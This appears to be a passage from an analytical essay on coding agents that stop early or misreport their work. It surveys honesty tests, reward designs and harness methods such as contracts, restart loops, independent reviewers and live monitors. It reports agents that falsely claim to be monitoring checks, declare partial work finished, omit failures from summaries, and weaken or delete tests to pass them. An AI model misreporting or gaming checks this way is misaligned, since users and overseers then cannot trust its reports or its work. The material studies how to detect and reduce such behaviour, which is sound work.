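Later tests measure reports more precisely. In Anthropic's test of honest code summaries, the model has to summarise the work in a prewritten transcript of a coding session. The transcript contains several failures that a user would probably miss, such as a test that didn't pass or a feature that nobody built. The test counts how often the summary omits the failures or otherwise misleads. *The More Honest AI Gets, the More Hidden Its Laziness* (2026) takes its figures for two models from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8, and Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) takes its figures for two others from the card for Claude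 Fable 5.

| Model | Dishonest or incomplete summaries |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 27.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.6% |

The fall is large, even if Anthropic adjusted the test between the two cards. Opus 4.8 also improved on a test of lazy investigation, in which a program's names and documentation are misleading and the model has to trace what the code does. Opus 4.7 guessed wrongly 25% of the time and Opus 4.8 never did. That result reflects how the model does the work, or at least how it checks it, as well as how it reports it. But successive models differ in many ways, so we can't tell from these figures which training change was responsible.

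Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 describes the model as markedly more honest in agentic work. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, suspects that Anthropic removed some training that had encouraged dishonesty, and that this also made the model easier to manipulate with hostile instructions. thezvi is guessing, because Anthropic has not disclosed whether it removed such training.

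Developers choose both these tests and what to train for. Anthropic calls the Opus 4.8 tests "toy" evaluations and warns that they are too short to predict behaviour in long sessions, where such failures are most likely. Internal users complained that Opus 4.8 hesitated and stopped early, and two sessions in the card show behaviour that the short tests miss.

In the first, which lasted three days, a user asked the agent to watch a set of automated checks until they all passed. The agent repeatedly reported that it was watching them, but the process it had started to do so had ended long before. The user often noticed failures before the agent did. When the user finally asked whether it was really watching, the agent admitted that it wasn't. It had kept repeating an earlier statement about its work without checking whether the statement was still true.

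In the second case, the user wanted to test a change to a billing system by running a scan and then checking the charges in its output. The agent had trouble getting the scan to run. When it succeeded, it reported the job as done and asked whether the user needed anything else. It had treated a step toward the goal as the goal. An agent trained only to report honestly could do the same, because the scan had finished.

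*The More Honest AI Gets, the More Hidden Its Laziness* argues that the model scores well and stops early for the same reason. In its account, training made the model attentive to whatever earns a score, so it is careful on tests and saves effort where nobody is checking. The article cites the speculation about graders in early training versions of Opus 4.8, but Anthropic did not see such explicit reasoning in the finished model.

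Transcript length is a simpler explanation than hidden effort-saving. A model can keep track of every failure when it summarises a short transcript, but not when it is three days into a session. Repeating the summary test with the same failures placed in much longer transcripts would show how much length matters. If the model still disclosed every failure, hidden effort-saving would be a more convincing explanation.

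Newer models still have these problems. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 886 internal sessions with Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly skipped checks that take almost no effort and presented guesses as facts, among other faults. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, though this concerned instructions to say false things, not reports of its own work. In the file reviews by outside researchers, Claude Opus 5 gave misleading reports far more often than the latest figures in the table suggest, although its rate in those reviews counts only the incomplete ones.

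### Rewards that check the work or the report

A developer who has good held-out tests can train on them directly. The trivial test in DeepMind's experiment increased the agent's reward only because the agent's own tests determined that reward. The experiment represented tasks such as research or complex software, where developers may have no reliable test and must rely partly on the agent's own description of success.

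A developer could also reward the agent when its report agrees with the log. The task reward and the report reward affect different things, as the example with 12 callers shows. As before, the agent can easily update eight callers and has a 50% chance of managing the other four. The task reward is the share of callers that pass a held-out test. The report reward is 1 if nothing in the log contradicts the report and 0 otherwise.

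| What the agent does | Held-out tests | Report compared with log |
|---|---|---|
| Updates eight and admits that four remain | 0.67 | 1 |
| Updates eight and claims all 12 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Plans eight, updates eight and mentions only those | 0.67 | 1 |
| Tries all 12 and reports the result accurately | 0.83 | 1 |

Held-out tests reward the agent for attempting the hard callers, but they don't reward an honest report. Comparing the report with the log removes the reward for the false claim, though the agent can still be rewarded for the short plan. Adding the two rewards together favours trying all 12 callers and reporting the result. It still doesn't distinguish an agent that admits skipping four callers from one that never mentions them, because the omission doesn't contradict the log. To catch it, the grader would also have to check the report against the request for anything missing.

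Each reward can also fail. When agents in *Building to the Test* could run the external tests, some passed them without building the library the user wanted, so the tests must cover the whole request and agents must not have access to them. The log can't show a gap that the agent never came across, such as four callers its search missed.

Yang and colleagues built a detector that catches most unfaithful claims, so it is feasible to check reports against the log automatically. But an agent trained against such a detector might learn to write reports too vague to check. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply. A developer would therefore need a second check that isn't used in training to see whether the reports had really improved.

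Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples of good work, is a more direct approach. Fu found that better examples greatly reduced early stopping after an easy test, but gave no figures. Examples in which an agent keeps working after its first passing test should change how the model works. Whether they also change how it reports its work depends on the closing messages in those examples.

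### Learning when to hand work back

An agent that doubts it can finish has an alternative to pretending, which is to hand the decision or the remaining work to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, studied when it should. Suppose an agent is right with probability p, a mistake costs c_w, and asking a person costs c_l. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_w, so the agent should act only if this is less than c_l, which means

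p > 1 − c_l / c_w

If a mistake is four times as bad as asking, the agent should act only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. The agent with a 50% chance of updating the last four callers correctly should therefore hand them back.

The rule works only if the agent accurately estimates its chance of success. An agent that overestimates this chance by 20 percentage points will act when the true probability is 55%, because it believes the probability is 75%. The models in the study were overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. Coding agents that judge their own work too favourably would make the same error and hand too few tasks back.

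The researchers tested eight models on one-off decisions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. The prompt usually stated how accurate a simple statistical prediction was for such cases. With no further help, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice between acting and asking 62.0% of the time when the penalty for a mistake was four times the penalty for asking. Telling the model both penalties and letting it reason at length raised the figure to 78.8%.

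DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then fine-tuned the model on worked examples that showed how to take the accuracy from the prompt, calculate the expected cost and compare it with the cost of asking. The model's choices became almost perfect, even on a set of film recommendations that it had not trained on. But it had not learned to judge its own chances. When the researchers removed the accuracy figure, it made one up and was right about 84% of the time.

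Coding agents seldom get such a figure. Training of this kind could still help them by making it normal to say "I have left these four for you". The agent would do less of the work but wouldn't report the task as finished. A model that tends to stop early could learn to hand back work it could have done, so developers would have to penalise needless requests for help.

The right information may also matter more than training for judging elapsed time. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the length of its past runs almost perfectly when it had timestamps, and badly without them. A developer could fine-tune a model on the recorded lengths of its own runs so that it stops estimating minutes of work as days. This would improve its estimates, but the agent would finish more work only if bad estimates had been preventing it from doing so.

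## Which working arrangements reduce it?

Most people who use coding agents can't retrain the model, but they can change the software around it, called the harness. A harness can make the agent define what counts as finished before it starts, send it back to work when it tries to stop, or leave the final decision to something other than the agent. Tests of these methods mostly measure how many tasks agents complete, and rarely whether the agents' reports become more accurate.

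### Agreeing on "done" before writing code

In March 2026, Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic described a harness that splits building an application among three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification, but leaves out technical detail because a mistake there would carry through to all the later work. A generator then writes the code in sprints, one feature at a time, and an evaluator tests it.

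Before each sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree on a "sprint contract". The generator writes code only after they agree. The evaluator then clicks through the running application as a user would and grades the sprint on criteria such as functionality and code quality. If any grade falls below its minimum, the sprint fails and the generator receives a detailed account of the faults.

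Rajasekaran gave this harness and a single agent, both using Claude Opus 4.5, the same one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games. The single agent's program looked right, but the characters in its games did not respond to the controls. The harness's planner turned the request into 16 features over ten sprints, and the contract for the third sprint had 27 criteria covering the level editor. The resulting game was playable, although one level had a wall too high to jump.

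The harness cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent. There was only one comparison, and the harness also had a longer specification and used far more compute, so we can't tell how much the contracts contributed.

At first, the evaluator was too lenient. It would find a real fault, decide that the fault didn't matter and approve the work. Rajasekaran read its logs for poor judgements and rewrote its instructions, repeating this several times before it graded reasonably. Models tend to judge their own work too favourably, and using a separate evaluator didn't fix the leniency by itself. But Rajasekaran found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work.

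Some parts of the harness became unnecessary as models improved. With Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran dropped the sprints, and presumably the contracts with them, and moved the evaluator to the end of the build. Rajasekaran kept the planner because the generator built less without it. The evaluator still helped with the hardest parts. When the new harness built a music program in about four hours for $124, the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound, though both features looked finished on screen.

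### A better target, but still a substitute

Suppose the generator proposes a contract to update 8 of a function's 12 callers. An evaluator that does its own search of the code can point out the other 4 before work starts, when adding them takes one line. The written contract makes the generator's assumption explicit, so another agent can challenge it.

If the evaluator misses the four callers too, the contract can do harm. The generator stops after eight callers, the evaluator checks those eight, and the user sees a pass from what looks like an independent reviewer. Without a contract, the evaluator might have gone back to the request and noticed the missing four. The risk is greater when both agents run on the same model, because they may misread the request in the same way.

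A detailed contract can also narrow the work to the criteria it lists. A level editor could meet all 27 criteria and still produce levels that nobody can finish. The final check should therefore start from the user's request and use the contract as one source of tests. Rajasekaran did not compare the harness with and without contracts, so the evidence for contracts is one practitioner's experience.

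### Sending the agent back to work

The simplest measure is to restart the agent when it stops. In a "Ralph loop", which *BenchmarkAnything* (2026) credits to Geoffrey Huntley, the harness repeatedly gives the agent the same specification until it succeeds.

In *LoopsBench*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents complete more tasks when they are restarted to continue unfinished work. The 112 tasks come from course projects, research code and the histories of real repositories, and each consists of parts that build on one another. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 19 tasks without restarts and 28 with them. GPT-5.5 went from 16 to 24. Evidently, the agents had been stopping early on some tasks they could finish. But even with restarts, the best agent failed three-quarters of the tasks.

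Li and colleagues also ran a Ralph loop and three other methods of keeping agents working. With every method, agents sometimes broke parts that had worked before. The Ralph loop completed the smallest share of tasks (7.84%), but the percentages can't all come from the same 112 tasks, so they don't rank the methods fairly.

A harness can also intervene when the agent tries to stop. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes hooks, which are commands and prompts that run automatically at set points in a Claude Code session. A user could have a hook run the tests when the agent tries to stop and send the agent back to work if any fail.

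*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 ways of getting agents to check their work, using seven models and about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks. In the bluntest method, when the agent first tried to finish, the harness sent a message that an automated check had found the task incomplete, although no check had taken place. The harness accepted the agent's next attempt to stop.

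The table shows the average change in the share of tasks solved, in percentage points, and the cost as a multiple of the usual cost. Where cost has two figures or ranges, the first is for Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and the second is for SWE-bench Verified.

| What the harness does | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the agent at the start to run and check its work | +3.3 | +3.9 | 1.08, 0.94 |
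| Asks for a recheck at the end, or when time is running short | +4.8 | +4.1 | 1.13, 1.20 |
| Says that the work is incomplete (three versions) | +2.1 to +6.0 | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.60–1.76, 1.48–1.56 |
| Has a separate model review the work (four versions) | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25, 1.00–1.04 |

The false message raised the success rate without identifying what was wrong, so some agents had stopped when they could still have improved their work. But agents normally failed about 45% of the Terminal-Bench runs, and even the most effective version of the message reduced that by only six percentage points. Preventing most of the failures would therefore have taken more than an instruction to keep going.

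The separate reviewer did better on Terminal-Bench and about as well on SWE-bench Verified, for much less money. The reviewer, a cheap model called Qwen3.7-Plus, started with a fresh context, ran the finished work and reported specific faults. In one task, an agent rewrote an old COBOL program in Python, and its version passed all the agent's own checks. The reviewer tried a payment larger than the balance and found that the new program wrote a minus sign, which the old file format had no room for. The agent then fixed the fault. An outside test can close part of the evaluation gap because it doesn't depend on the agent's choice of checks.

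Some reviewers worked from the task alone, while others also used the agent's claims to help decide what to test. Neither approach was consistently better. This is mildly reassuring about contracts, because it suggests that a reviewer can see the agent's account of its work without being misled by it. However, these reviewers had instructions to try to disprove every claim, and an evaluator that has agreed to a contract may be less suspicious of it.

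In the standard version, the reviewer checked the agent's work only once, so the agent could say it had fixed a fault without fixing it. Allowing up to four rounds of review raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench from 62.7% to 66.1%.

### Who decides that the work is finished?

Some harnesses don't let the agent decide whether its work counts as complete. *SemaPLC* (2026) describes one for writing industrial controller code. The harness compares the agent's success claims with the log of tool calls and treats any unsupported claim as unchecked. Every edit cancels the earlier test results, so a pass always applies to the current code. After two failed repairs of the same fault, the harness can return the work as incomplete.

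Like a reward based on the log, required checks would still miss the four callers unless one of the checks covered them. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examines fifty public loops and argues that designing the check matters more than writing the prompt, but it leaves measuring this to later work.

If an agent can't change the items on its task list, it can't make the job look complete by deleting one or moving it to "phase two". If the system in Lee's study had worked from such a list, the test that it deleted would have stayed there as unfinished. But an agent can still tick an item falsely, and a fixed list of eight callers is worse than an editable one if the agent later discovers four more. It would be better to let the agent add items but not remove them.

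The support for fixed lists comes from practitioners. For example, InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* quotes a LinkedIn post in which Artem Bredikhin credits structured feature lists, enforced testing and regularly saved progress with keeping long jobs on course. The post includes no measurements and doesn't separate the effect of the lists from the effects of testing and saving progress.

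### Steering the agent during the run

A check at the end may come too late, after the agent has used up its time or budget. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LivePlan, which monitors an agent as it fixes bugs. It sorts each step into one of the four phases of a standard plan, from finding the relevant code to validating the patch. If the agent tries to submit an unvalidated patch, LivePlan blocks the submission and sends advice. It also sends advice when the agent repeats itself or spends more than seven steps in one phase.

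Fixed rules determine when the agent gets advice, which a stronger model usually writes. Liu and colleagues separated the effects of timing and advice by testing a version that used the same rules but sent only prewritten messages. The table shows the share of bugs fixed on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | No monitoring | Rules with prewritten messages | LivePlan |
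|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 25.0% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 18.9% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.2% | 58.0% |

Across both benchmarks, LivePlan raised success rates by 5.0 to 15.2 percentage points. Most of the gain on SWE-bench Pro came from adding the stronger model's advice. Enforcing the phases with prewritten messages helped much less. On tasks where two unmonitored runs had given the same result, this enforcement added 0 to 3.8 points, while the full system added 3.4 to 9.9.

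LivePlan is therefore weak evidence that making agents complete every phase gets the task done. The plan also came from the harness rather than the agent. The rules check only whether an agent has validated its patch, so a trivial test would satisfy them. More capable agents may also need such rules less. DeepSeek-V3 tried to skip a phase in 80.7% of its SWE-bench Pro runs, compared with 1.9% for MiniMax-M2.5.

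In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested a similar system on developers' everyday work at Meta. Every few steps, a second model checks for repeated tool failures, loops and departures from the user's instructions, and sends the agent a correction when it finds one. After a single correction, agents recovered in 90.9% of cases. An agent counted as recovered if it made progress without repeating the problem in the next 15 steps, even if it didn't finish the task. Some agents had already recovered before a delayed correction arrived.

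A 15-day trial that switched Wink on for half of the traffic gives a better measure of its value. With Wink on, engineers had to step in 4.2% less often per session. This is only weak evidence about unfinished work, because Wink has no category for stopping early. Among the sampled cases in which agents did not recover, 22% had stopped prematurely and 37% had ignored the correction. Nanda and colleagues also found that a correction could prompt an agent to end its turn and ask the user what to do.

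### Can forced continuation backfire?

An agent that has to continue may do needless work. After the false message in Zhang and colleagues' study, agents typically took another 12 to 19 steps on Terminal-Bench and changed files in 86% to 96% of runs. More than half of the unprompted runs were already correct, so agents must often have changed work that needed no repair. On average they fixed more than they broke, but the extra checking could do damage. When the harness prompted Kimi-K2.7-Code to recheck a website it had set up, the agent published test content to the site, left it there and failed the task.

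Worse, the agent may learn to satisfy the check instead of finishing the work. Lee's repair system weakened one test and deleted another only after repeated failures, so a limit of three attempts would have prevented both.

A simple calculation shows why the number of attempts matters. Suppose that on each attempt an agent has a 20% chance of doing the job properly and a 5% chance of passing the check some other way. Otherwise it fails and tries again. If every attempt has the same chances, the share of tasks that end in a false pass within n attempts is

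0.05 × (1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … + 0.75ⁿ⁻¹)

The chance of a false pass is 5% after one attempt, about 12% after three, and 20% if the loop continues until the check passes. Genuine successes increase in the same proportion, so continuing may still be worthwhile. But if the agent can't do the task, every pass is false, and the chance of getting one within 20 attempts is 64%.

The check may also weaken over time. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which describes a harness that ignores the agent's own claim to have finished, predicts that changes in the surrounding files will gradually make such checks worse at catching bad work. Nobody complains when a check accepts bad work, so the decline is easy to miss. The paper proposes an experiment that runs the same examples through a check as the project changes, to see whether it still rejects the bad ones, but has no results yet.

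These problems justify limiting forced continuation but not abandoning it. A harness can keep the test files out of the agent's reach, have a separate model inspect the result, and allow only a few attempts. It also needs to let the agent report that the task is unfinished when those attempts run out, since otherwise the agent can end the run only by passing the check.
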